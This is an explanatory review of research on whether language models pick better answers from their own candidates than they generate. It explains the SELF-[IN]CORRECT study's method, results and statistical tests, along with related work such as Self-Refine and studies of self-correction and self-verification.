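# SELF-[IN]CORRECT: do language models choose among their own answers better than they produce them?

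## Before April 2024: the belief that judging an answer is easier than producing one

Six researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote SELF-[IN]CORRECT, a study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked whether a model scores higher when it picks the best of several of its own answers than when it simply answers. They found no reliable gain on tasks in mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. The study appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in April 2025, a year after its first release.

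The finding bears on the assumption that a model recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. Much work depends on this assumption, both on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers, and on self-improvement, in which a model's own judgements are used to improve its performance. By early 2024 there was evidence for and against it, mostly from experiments that measured something slightly different.

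### Sampling, judging and revising

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Under sampling, it draws the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities, so repeated runs on one question give different answers, called candidates.

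A setting called temperature, written T, controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.7 moves them to about 0.88 and 0.12, and 2 moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Raising the temperature makes the candidates more varied but also produces more errors.

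Discrimination means choosing the best of several candidates. Verification means judging a single answer, for example as correct or incorrect. Revision means writing a new answer with the old one in view. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. It might, for instance, choose the better of two wrong answers and then judge it correct. Revision is the most demanding because the model has to keep its good answers and replace its bad ones with better ones.

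### Why judging looked easier

Part of the case for this belief came from human problem-solving. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by the educational psychologist Patricia Alexander for the view that humans often find it easier to tell a good solution from a bad one than to devise a solution.

The other part came from computer science. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". They were answering the objection to self-correction that if a model understood its mistakes, it could have avoided them in the first place. They compared this to the relation between the classes P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. In 3-SAT, one of their test problems, the task is to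 set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the clauses, but finding one that works may mean searching a space that doubles with each added variable. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 possible settings.

The analogy is loose. Mathematicians have proved only that whatever a computer can solve quickly it can also check quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems are quick to check and slow to solve, but no one has proved it. In some everyday cases, judging is also harder than producing. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, gave two examples in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike's 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our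 alignment approach*, nonetheless lists "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five grounds for optimism about making AI systems safe. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

Even when a problem's answers are easy to check, a model benefits only if it actually carries out the check. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly and colleagues, 2023) tested this with graph colouring, where the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Anyone can check a colouring by going through the links one by one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted only 2 of the 100 correct and optimal colourings it was given. It typically rejected a colouring by naming two points of the same colour and claiming a link between them that did not exist. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations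 of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the full set of 500 colourings, which also included colourings with a single wrong link, colourings with too many colours, random colourings and colourings produced by a model.

### Self-Refine

The best-known scheme to rely on a model's own judgement came from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. Their inspiration was the way people redraft, as when someone types "Send me the data ASAP", notices how rude it sounds and softens it. In Self-Refine a single model plays every part, under three different prompts:

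1. The model answers the question.
2. The model reads the question and its answer and writes feedback, which should be specific and name a concrete change.
3. The model writes a new answer with all earlier answers and feedback in view.

The model repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, stopping early if its feedback is that nothing needs changing. In one example, it writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. In its feedback, it notes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, then it revises the program to use the formula. The model gets no further training and no outside help except the worked examples in its prompts.

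Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4's coverage of required words in a writing task rose from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. For dialogue, the figures were 25.4% before and 74.6% after. These add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of a head-to-head preference vote rather than evidence that quality tripled.

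Math scores hardly changed. GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points. The model could evidently fix some of its wrong answers but seldom noticed that they were wrong. Feedback also mattered when ChatGPT rewrote a text to reverse its sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

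### Evidence that models could judge their own answers

Saunders and colleagues ran a similar test two years before Jiang and colleagues. Their generation score was the average quality of one answer. For discrimination, the model produced two answers, rated how likely each was to contain a flaw, and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. The generator-discriminator gap is how much better the kept answer was, on average, than a single answer. In the main task, models summarised one aspect of a text and human labellers judged the quality. Four smaller tasks, including 3-SAT and adding six-digit numbers, had answers that a program could check. The gap was positive except where a model could not do the task at all.

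However, Saunders and colleagues had fine-tuned these models (trained them further) to judge answers, using human verdicts about which summaries contained flaws. For each of the smaller tasks, they used 100,000 verdicts from a program with access to the right answers, and half of those verdicts were on wrong answers. The positive gap is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to pick among its own answers when given correct labels, but weak evidence that it can do so without them. The larger models also improved their summaries by writing critiques and revising, but drawing eight fresh answers and keeping the one with the best score worked about as well.

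In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, studied verification without such training. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to "true". They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. In the main tests, the prompt included 20 worked examples of such judgements.

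Answers with a P(True) above one half were right considerably more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification was improving faster than generation, in line with the intuition that checking is easier. Without worked examples, however, P(True) stayed around 50% and was not very informative. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to classify than their own, perhaps because a model's own errors are necessarily ones it finds plausible. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers but much less with long ones.

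A bigger obstacle to reading this as support for self-correction, which Saunders and colleagues had pointed out, is that a model can look like a good judge merely by telling hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong. If it recognises the hard half and withholds those answers, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 50% to 100%. Withholding wrong answers is useful, but self-correction requires a better answer to the same question, which the model doesn't have for any of the 100.

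### Evidence that self-correction made answers worse

Majority voting, or self-consistency, uses several candidates without asking the model to judge them, which takes less computation. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are all different. The method needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

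Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, and Wang and colleagues noted in a footnote that it could not distinguish well between the two.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used majority voting as the standard of comparison in their critique of self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They noticed that some earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, since a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. They then tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises by its own judgement,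 with no outside feedback. Accuracy fell on both main benchmarks, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge).

| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one round | After two rounds | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
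| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these drops in accuracy are stronger evidence than others. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, but the other models answered 200 questions from each, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss on GSM8K amounts to three questions. With a different feedback prompt, it lost only one. The drops for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA are far too large to be due to chance. The prompt may be partly responsible for them, because asking a model to look for problems can make it more likely to choose another plausible option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

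Huang and colleagues made two further points about fair comparison. First, any method that calls the model several times should be compared with majority voting over the same number of answers. On GSM8K, a debate scheme in which three copies of a model criticise one another reached 83.0% after nine responses, while a vote among nine reached 88.2%. Second, the first prompt should include any task instructions that the feedback step supplies. In Self-Refine's word-coverage task, the original prompt had not clearly told the model to use all the required words, but the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction into the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

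Later research kept their standards. Kamoi and colleagues' survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which prompted feedback from the model itself had succeeded on general tasks, though reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning did help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) still uses Self-Refine as a baseline, with generic feedback prompts following Huang and colleagues. These results don't establish how well models discriminate among their own answers, because a revision could fail through poor judgement, an inability to write anything better, or a prompt that disrupts the model's answer.

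### Choosing the right answer from a list

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, separated judging from rewriting. They proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person who produced it would have. They hypothesized that if a human and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the human will be clearly better at understanding them.

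They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, from dialogue to summarising. In the generative version, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged it. In the discriminative version, the model and people each picked the correct answer from a list of options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat humans at producing answers but lost to them at choosing; on 7, both models did. The models' accuracy at choosing depended heavily on the quality of the wrong options. On XSUM, a news summarising task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Human accuracy stayed high in both conditions. In a separate test, the models often made mistakes when they answered questions about passages they had just written.

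These results compare models with people, so they do not show that models choose worse than they produce. A model could improve its answers by choosing among them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people chose better. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024) reports that models did worse at evaluating answers than at giving them on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. But these are different tasks, and a score on one does not translate simply into a score on the other.

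West and colleagues also didn't test whether a model can choose among its own answers, as self-correction requires. Their lists always contained a correct answer, alongside distractors that they made themselves or took from existing datasets. When a model chooses among its own answers, the wrong ones were plausible enough for it to generate, and on a hard question every answer may be wrong.

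## The 2024 study: method, results and statistical strength

Jiang and colleagues had each model choose among its own answers and compared its choices with random ones.

### How the scores work

In the generation phase, the model produces several candidate answers to each question (four, in the published prompts) at a temperature of 0.7. A program picks one candidate at random and scores it with the benchmark's usual metric. The average over all questions is the generation score, S_gen. A random candidate is on average as good as a single answer generated at the same temperature, so S_gen measures how well the model does when it answers each question once.

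In the discrimination phase, the same model sees the question again with all its candidates, numbered 1 to 4, after two or three worked examples of such choices. It replies with the number of the best candidate, this time at temperature 0. The average score of the candidates it picks is the discrimination score, S_disc. The study's main measure is the difference:

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

A positive DG-DIFF means that the model picks better than chance among its own candidates, but not necessarily better than a majority vote, the baseline Huang and colleagues had argued for.

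Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a trivia question about the last US state to bring back alcohol after Prohibition. The model's four candidate answers are "Utah", "Utah (State)", "State of Utah" and "Miami", and the example treats Utah as correct. The random pick is "Utah", which scores 1. When asked to choose, the model picks "Miami", which scores 0, so this question contributes −1 to the total before averaging. Since three of the four candidates are correct, a random pick would score 0.75 on average. The model's choice could therefore beat that average by at most 0.25 but fall short of it by as much as 0.75.

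If all four candidates are right, or all four wrong, the choice makes no difference. Only questions with both right and wrong candidates can move DG-DIFF, and their number sets the perfect-choice score, the score a model would reach if it always picked the best candidate. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with four right candidates | 60 | 30 |
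| Questions with four wrong candidates | 30 | 0 |
| Questions with two right and two wrong | 10 | 70 |
| S_gen (expected) | 65 | 65 |
| S_disc | 68 | 68 |
| DG-DIFF | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect-choice score | 70 | 100 |

Model A chose well, picking a correct candidate on 8 of the 10 questions where the choice mattered. Model B did so on 38 of 70, or 54%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Both models still have a DG-DIFF of 3.

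Jiang and colleagues' tables give neither the perfect-choice score nor the number of questions with both right and wrong candidates. A small DG-DIFF could therefore mean that a model judged poorly or that few questions gave it such a mix to choose from. Jiang and colleagues say they used a low sampling temperature so that all candidates would be highly probable, but a low temperature also makes candidates more alike. The strongest models also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo's S_gen on GSM8K was 93.6%, so even perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

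### Tasks and models

The questions came from four benchmarks. Two of them were GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, with 17,944 trivia questions that the models had to answer without consulting documents. Both are scored by the percentage of correct answers.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat a popular falsehood, such as what happens to someone hit by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3 models, one to judge whether answers are truthful and the other to judge whether they are informative. The score is the percentage of answers judged to be both. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, supplied 160 items, and GPT-4 scored each reply out of ten. Because models do the scoring on both benchmarks, some of the difference between S_gen and S_disc may reflect scoring errors.

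The 14 models ranged from Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. Five were base models (three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two of LLaMA-3), trained only to predict text. The other nine had further training to follow instructions: the Chat and Instruct versions of the same LLaMA models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Jiang and colleagues excluded GPT-4-turbo from MT-Bench because GPT-4 would have been scoring its own answers, which left 55 comparisons.

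### Results

The table shows DG-DIFF for five of the models, with S_gen and S_disc in brackets. The MT-Bench column is in points out of ten, and the others are in percentage points.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −16.9 (37.1 → 20.2) | −0.6 (9.2 → 8.6) | −4.7 (30.5 → 25.8) | −0.09 |
| LLaMA-2 70B-Chat | −1.6 (47.8 → 46.2) | −5.9 (42.5 → 36.6) | 0.9 (48.6 → 49.5) | −0.17 |
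| LLaMA-3 70B | 1.1 (64.2 → 65.3) | 1.1 (77.7 → 78.8) | 0.8 (36.8 → 37.6) | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 (67.1 → 69.2) | 1.1 (75.3 → 76.4) | 0.4 (65.7 → 66.1) | 0.17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.2 (79.9 → 80.1) | 0.7 (93.6 → 94.3) | 1.7 (77.4 → 79.1) | not tested |
| Average of all models tested | −0.99 | −0.76 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

DG-DIFF was positive in 28 of the 55 comparisons, zero in 2 and negative in 25. The largest gain was 3.2 points, by LLaMA-2 70B on TriviaQA. These results don't fit the expectation that models pick clearly better answers than they produce.

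Jiang and colleagues also noticed that stronger models tended to do better. The four they name, LLaMA-3 70B, its Instruct version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, had a positive DG-DIFF in 14 of 15 comparisons. The gains were small, averaging about one point on GSM8K and TriviaQA and half a point on TruthfulQA. The count overstates the evidence because they picked out the four after seeing the results, but it would still be unlikely if strong models chose no better than chance. The trend also has exceptions. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2 70B-Chat lost 5.9 points by choosing, while the 7B version lost 2.8.

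Training to follow instructions did not reliably help, although such training usually includes many classification tasks that resemble choosing from a list. On GSM8K, the base version of LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points and the Chat version lost 5.9. With LLaMA-3 8B, by contrast, the base version lost 3.6 points and the Instruct version gained 1.0.

### Invalid choices

The average on TriviaQA is negative because of one model, LLaMA-2 7B, which lost 16.9 points. The other 13 models average about +0.2 points.

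In 25.8% of cases, this model did not give a valid number for its choice, and Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of its worst candidate. They considered this lenient, since an unusable reply in the generation phase scores zero. But a person using such a system could fall back on a random candidate, which would leave the score on those questions unchanged on average.

The rule for invalid replies could account for roughly 9.6 of the 16.9 points lost (0.258 × 37.1). This assumes that a random candidate would have been right on 37.1% of the questions with invalid replies, as it was overall, and that the worst candidate was always wrong. The rest of the loss would have to come from bad choices. When Jiang and colleagues asked the model to write out its preferred answer instead of a number, S_disc rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, even though the share of invalid replies rose slightly, to 28.0%. Much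 of the loss therefore seems to come from the numbered format, though the model still did worse than chance when it wrote out its answers.

The rule may also have hidden part of a gain for LLaMA-2 70B, which gave invalid replies to 13.3% of the GSM8K questions and still had a DG-DIFF of 2.2 points. By the same reasoning, the rule lowered its score by up to 5.9 points, so with a random fallback its DG-DIFF could have been as high as 8. Jiang and colleagues argue that invalid replies did not affect their overall findings because the average rate was low, often under 5%. That is reasonable for most models, but they list four problem cases with rates from 13.1% to 25.8%.

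### What the significance tests can show

Jiang and colleagues tested whether each gain could be due to chance. Their null hypothesis, which a test assumes unless the data count strongly against it, was the SELF-[IN]CORRECT hypothesis itself, DG-DIFF ≤ 0. For each positive result, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a gain at least that large if the true DG-DIFF were zero, and would reject the hypothesis if the p-value was below 0.05. They report that they could not reject it in 54 of 56 experiments, and count this as support. Their table has 55 comparisons, so the figure should be 53 of 55. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on TriviaQA.

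However, failing to reject a hypothesis does not establish it. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a test either rejects the null hypothesis or is inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues cite this guide, and Daniel Khashabi is an author of both works. A study with ten questions per benchmark would almost never have rejected the SELF-[IN]CORRECT hypothesis, even if it were false. The guide also describes a method better suited to showing that a difference is negligible. The researcher decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those under one point, and then calculates the probability, given the data, that the true difference falls in that range.

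How much we can learn from an undecided result depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect. Researchers usually want at least 80%. Power is low when the test set and the true gain are both small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that several popular language benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were claiming on them.

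For the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores every question on which the random pick and the model's pick get the same score and looks only at the discordant pairs, the questions where the two scores differ. Let b be the number of questions on which only the model's pick is right, and c the number on which only the random pick is right. The test calculates

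z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With 60 questions in favour of the model's pick and 40 against, z is 2 and p is about 0.02. With 510 in favour and 490 against, the lead is the same 20 questions, but z is only 0.63 and p is about 0.26. (The study's appendix prints the p-value with an extra factor of one half. That formula can't give a value above 0.25, yet the results table includes 0.50, so the printed formula is evidently not the one used.)

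If a fifth of the questions are discordant, the test has 80% power only for true gains of at least about 3.1 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on TruthfulQA. No model gained that much on either benchmark, so the tests would usually have failed to detect gains of the size observed. For instance, GPT-3.5-turbo's gain of 1.1 points on GSM8K would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 3.5, which includes both no gain and a gain that many developers would welcome. MT-Bench has even fewer items, at 160. For that benchmark, Jiang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains outrank the losses. The lowest p-value was 0.23.

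TriviaQA is large enough to detect a gain of about 0.8 points under the same assumption. But its published p-values do not fit its size. The check below is not in the paper and uses only the published scores:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1 points. On 17,944 questions, that is a lead of about 377 questions, so b − c = 377.
2. The published p-value is 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33.
3. Rearranging the formula gives b + c = (377 / 2.33)², or about 26,000 discordant pairs.

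That is more than the number of questions in the set. Rounding can't explain the excess, because even the most favourable unrounded values require over 20,000 pairs. GSM8K has the same problem, where GPT-3.5-turbo's p-value of 0.37 implies about 1,900 discordant pairs among 1,319 questions. The TruthfulQA values are compatible with its 817 questions.

Jiang and colleagues do not state how many questions the tests used. They may have run the tests on a sample of the questions. If the scores came from the same sample, the p-values may be correct, but the study had much less power than its listed sizes suggest. If the scores cover the full set, the p-values are too high and the hypothesis fails more often than reported. For example, LLaMA-3 70B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA, with a published p-value of 0.09. The random pick was wrong on 35.8% of questions and the model's pick on 34.7%, so exactly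 one of the two was wrong on at most 70.5% of questions. A lead of 197 questions on the full set then gives a p-value of at most 0.04.

The same calculation for every model on the full set gives at least five rejections on TriviaQA instead of two, adding LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 70B and LLaMA-3 70B-Instruct. One of the two LLaMA-3 70B rejections needs some caution, because the table lists identical TriviaQA scores for the base and Instruct versions, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Two rejections in 55 tests are no more than chance would produce if every true DG-DIFF were zero, but five in 14 would be hard to attribute to chance. The gains would still be only one to three points.

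### Changes between versions

The study also changed between its first release and publication. The first version, which one online copy still titles *Creating Trumps Critiquing* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covered nine models and gave no p-values. It reported an average rate of invalid choices of about 10%, while the later versions report "often less than 5%". Its hypothesis was that models are "not universally better" at discriminating, and it allowed DG-DIFF to be slightly above zero. The later versions changed the wording to "not reliably better" and added the stricter condition that DG-DIFF is zero or less. That condition does not follow from the new wording, because a model that gained two points on most tasks and lost two on the rest would not be reliably better at choosing, but its average DG-DIFF would be above zero.

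Two of the larger gains on GSM8K shrank in the later version, Mixtral's from 4.3 points to 1.3 and LLaMA-2 70B's from 3.2 to 2.2. S_disc stayed the same for both models, while S_gen rose from 56.6% to 59.6% for Mixtral and from 43.0% to 44.0% for LLaMA-2 70B. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the change, and an appendix to the later version still lists the old 43.0% for LLaMA-2 70B. S_gen depends on one randomly picked answer per question, so a new set of picks could have caused some of the change. Averaging the scores of all four candidates would have removed that noise with little extra work.

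The conference version and the longer version with appendices also give different MT-Bench scores for six models. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, scores 3.47 in one and 5.47 in the other, though DG-DIFF is the same in both. The change to Mixtral's GSM8K score matters more. By the calculation used for LLaMA-3 70B, however many pairs were discordant, a gain of 4.3 points on 1,319 questions would have had a p-value below 0.05, low enough to reject the hypothesis. The published p-value for the revised gain of 1.3 points is 0.37.

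## The authors' further experiments: prompts, training objectives and self-correction

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the discrimination prompt, the models' training objective or the plausibility of the wrong candidates could explain why DG-DIFF was often small or negative. They compared their result with Self-Refine and self-rewarding training, two methods in which a model appears to judge its own output successfully.

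### Changing the prompt

Most of the prompt experiments used the three LLaMA-2 Chat models, because their DG-DIFF on GSM8K, TriviaQA and MT-Bench was mostly negative. Jiang and colleagues doubled or tripled the number of worked examples in the discrimination prompt, or added written reasoning to the examples. The table shows DG-DIFF in each case.

| Benchmark | Model | Original prompt | Twice the examples | Three times the examples | With reasoning |
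|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B-Chat | −2.8 | −1.4 | 0.1 | already included |
| GSM8K | 13B-Chat | −5.5 | −5.9 | −6.8 | already included |
| GSM8K | 70B-Chat | −5.9 | −5.8 | −3.9 | already included |
| TriviaQA | 7B-Chat | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 13B-Chat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 70B-Chat | −1.6 | −1.7 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7B-Chat | −0.13 | −0.09 | too long | −0.06 |
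| MT-Bench | 13B-Chat | −0.51 | −0.53 | too long | −0.41 |
| MT-Bench | 70B-Chat | −0.17 | −0.19 | too long | −0.18 |

With three times as many examples, the average on GSM8K rose from −4.7 to −3.5, but the 13B model's score fell. Some of the rise may be chance, because Jiang and colleagues picked these models for their low scores, and scores that are low partly by chance tend to rise when measured again.

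Adding reasoning to the prompt made little difference on TriviaQA and MT-Bench. The original GSM8K prompt already included it. One of its worked examples goes through all four candidate answers and identifies the mistake in one that gives 16 × 3 as 64. Even with such examples, choosing among their own answers hurt the Chat models more on GSM8K than on TriviaQA.

The study's appendices report two smaller checks. Jiang and colleagues reworded the instruction for LLaMA-2 13B-Chat on GSM8K, asking it to evaluate the candidates critically. Its S_disc was 21.9%, compared with 22.8% under the original wording, and its S_gen was 28.3%. They also had the 7B and 70B Chat models score each candidate separately. Keeping the highest-scored candidate gave 17.5% and 37.9% on GSM8K, close to the 17.6% and 36.6% from choosing from a list. Across GSM8K and MT-Bench, the highest-scored candidate was the best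 one in 24.5% to 28.0% of cases. A random pick would be right 25% of the time if exactly one of the four candidates were best.

These checks make it unlikely that one unlucky phrase caused the result for the LLaMA-2 Chat models. But prompts can differ much more than these did. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared two scoring prompts on a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 70B, using answers that people had ranked. With a rubric that gave one point for each of five qualities, the model's ordering of a pair of answers matched people's 65.1% of the time. With a prompt that described five grades of quality, it matched only 26.6% of the time. (Random ordering would give 50%, so the second prompt probably produced many ties.) Jiang and colleagues did not try their prompt changes on GPT-4-turbo or the LLaMA-3 models, where a better prompt might have enlarged the existing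 gains.

### Next-token prediction as a possible cause

All 14 models in the main experiments are autoregressive, so in their initial training they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Jiang and colleagues suggested that this training resembles generating an answer more than choosing one, which might partly explain why the models choose no better than they generate.

The main alternative is span corruption, which hides short stretches of a text and trains the model to restore them. For example, in the sentence "The Seine flows through Paris to the sea", an autoregressive model predicts "Paris" from "The Seine flows through". A model trained with span corruption might instead predict "flows through" from "The Seine ... Paris to the sea", using the words on both sides of the gap.

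Jiang and colleagues tested two Google models of this kind, the only prominent open ones they knew of. Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) was trained with span corruption, and Flan-UL2 (20 billion) on a mixture of similar restoration tasks.

| Benchmark | Flan-T5-XXL | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5.8 (28.7 → 34.5) | 4.2 (52.7 → 56.9) |
| TruthfulQA | 6.0 (20.1 → 26.1) | 4.8 (31.3 → 36.1) |
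| GSM8K | 1.1 (13.3 → 14.4) | 0.5 (21.6 → 22.1) |
| MT-Bench | −0.06 (2.02 → 1.96) | 0.16 (1.98 → 2.14) |

The study gives the difference for Flan-T5-XXL on GSM8K as 1.3, but the scores beside it differ by 1.1. On TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, both models gained more than any of the autoregressive models, whose largest gains were 3.2 and 2.1 points. Jiang and colleagues rejected the SELF-[IN]CORRECT hypothesis on both benchmarks.

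These models differ in more than their training objective. They learned from different text, and the Flan models were further trained on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, which differs from the instruction training of the LLaMA Chat models. The Flan models may also have produced a mix of right and wrong candidates more often, which could raise DG-DIFF even if the models were no better at judging them.

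One comparison within the study also counts against the explanation. On TriviaQA, the autoregressive LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points (53.2 → 56.4), while Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 from almost the same starting score. A proper test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same text and given the same later fine-tuning, that differ only in their training objective. Jiang and colleagues also advise caution about the cause.

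### Easier wrong answers

If next-token training prevented models from choosing well, they should choose badly whatever the candidates are. Jiang and colleagues tested this by making the wrong candidates easier to reject. On TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong candidate with the correct answer to a different question. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided each wrong answer by 100.

DG-DIFF rose on both benchmarks. On TriviaQA, S_disc exceeded S_gen by a wide margin, and on GSM8K every model tested improved. So these autoregressive models could choose sensibly from a list of candidates, but they had difficulty rejecting their own wrong answers. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues, who found that a model's own answers are harder for it to classify than those of smaller models.

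But the easier task may not require much knowledge. When a question asks for a US state, a model can reject the name of a singer without knowing which state is correct. On GSM8K, dividing by 100 can turn 16 flips into 0.16 flips, which is obviously wrong. The experiment shows that models can reject absurd answers, but not how plausible a wrong answer has to be before they fail. Testing wrong answers of increasing plausibility would have shown that.

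### Running Self-Refine again

Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, had improved results on many tasks, which is puzzling if models choose no better than they generate. Jiang and colleagues reran five of its seven tasks. They left out mathematics, where Self-Refine had hardly improved results in the original study, and code optimisation, which was complex to run. After a model revised an answer, the same model chose between the revision and the previous version.

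| Task | Revision preferred | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 58.7% | Text simply became more and more positive |
| Constrained generation (using required words) | 54.7% | Each sentence extended the previous one |
| Code readability | 53.3% | Variable names simply became longer |
| Dialogue | 52.4% | The model's own scores did not rise steadily |
| Acronym generation | 46.5% | The model's own scores did not rise steadily |

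Jiang and colleagues summarise this as a preference for the revision "around 54%" of the time, though the plain average of the five figures is 53.1%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that some of the improvement in the original study had little to do with good feedback. In constrained generation, Madaan and colleagues had found that average coverage of the required words rose from 29.0% to 49.7% over three rounds. But a model that keeps its old sentence and adds to it cannot lose any words it has already used, and may add a few required ones even if it ignores the feedback. In the example that Jiang and colleagues print, the feedback is very poor and lists "club" and "owner" as missing from a sentence that contains both. The longer versions still add required words, including "friend", "mother" and "patient", so they are better by the task's own measure.

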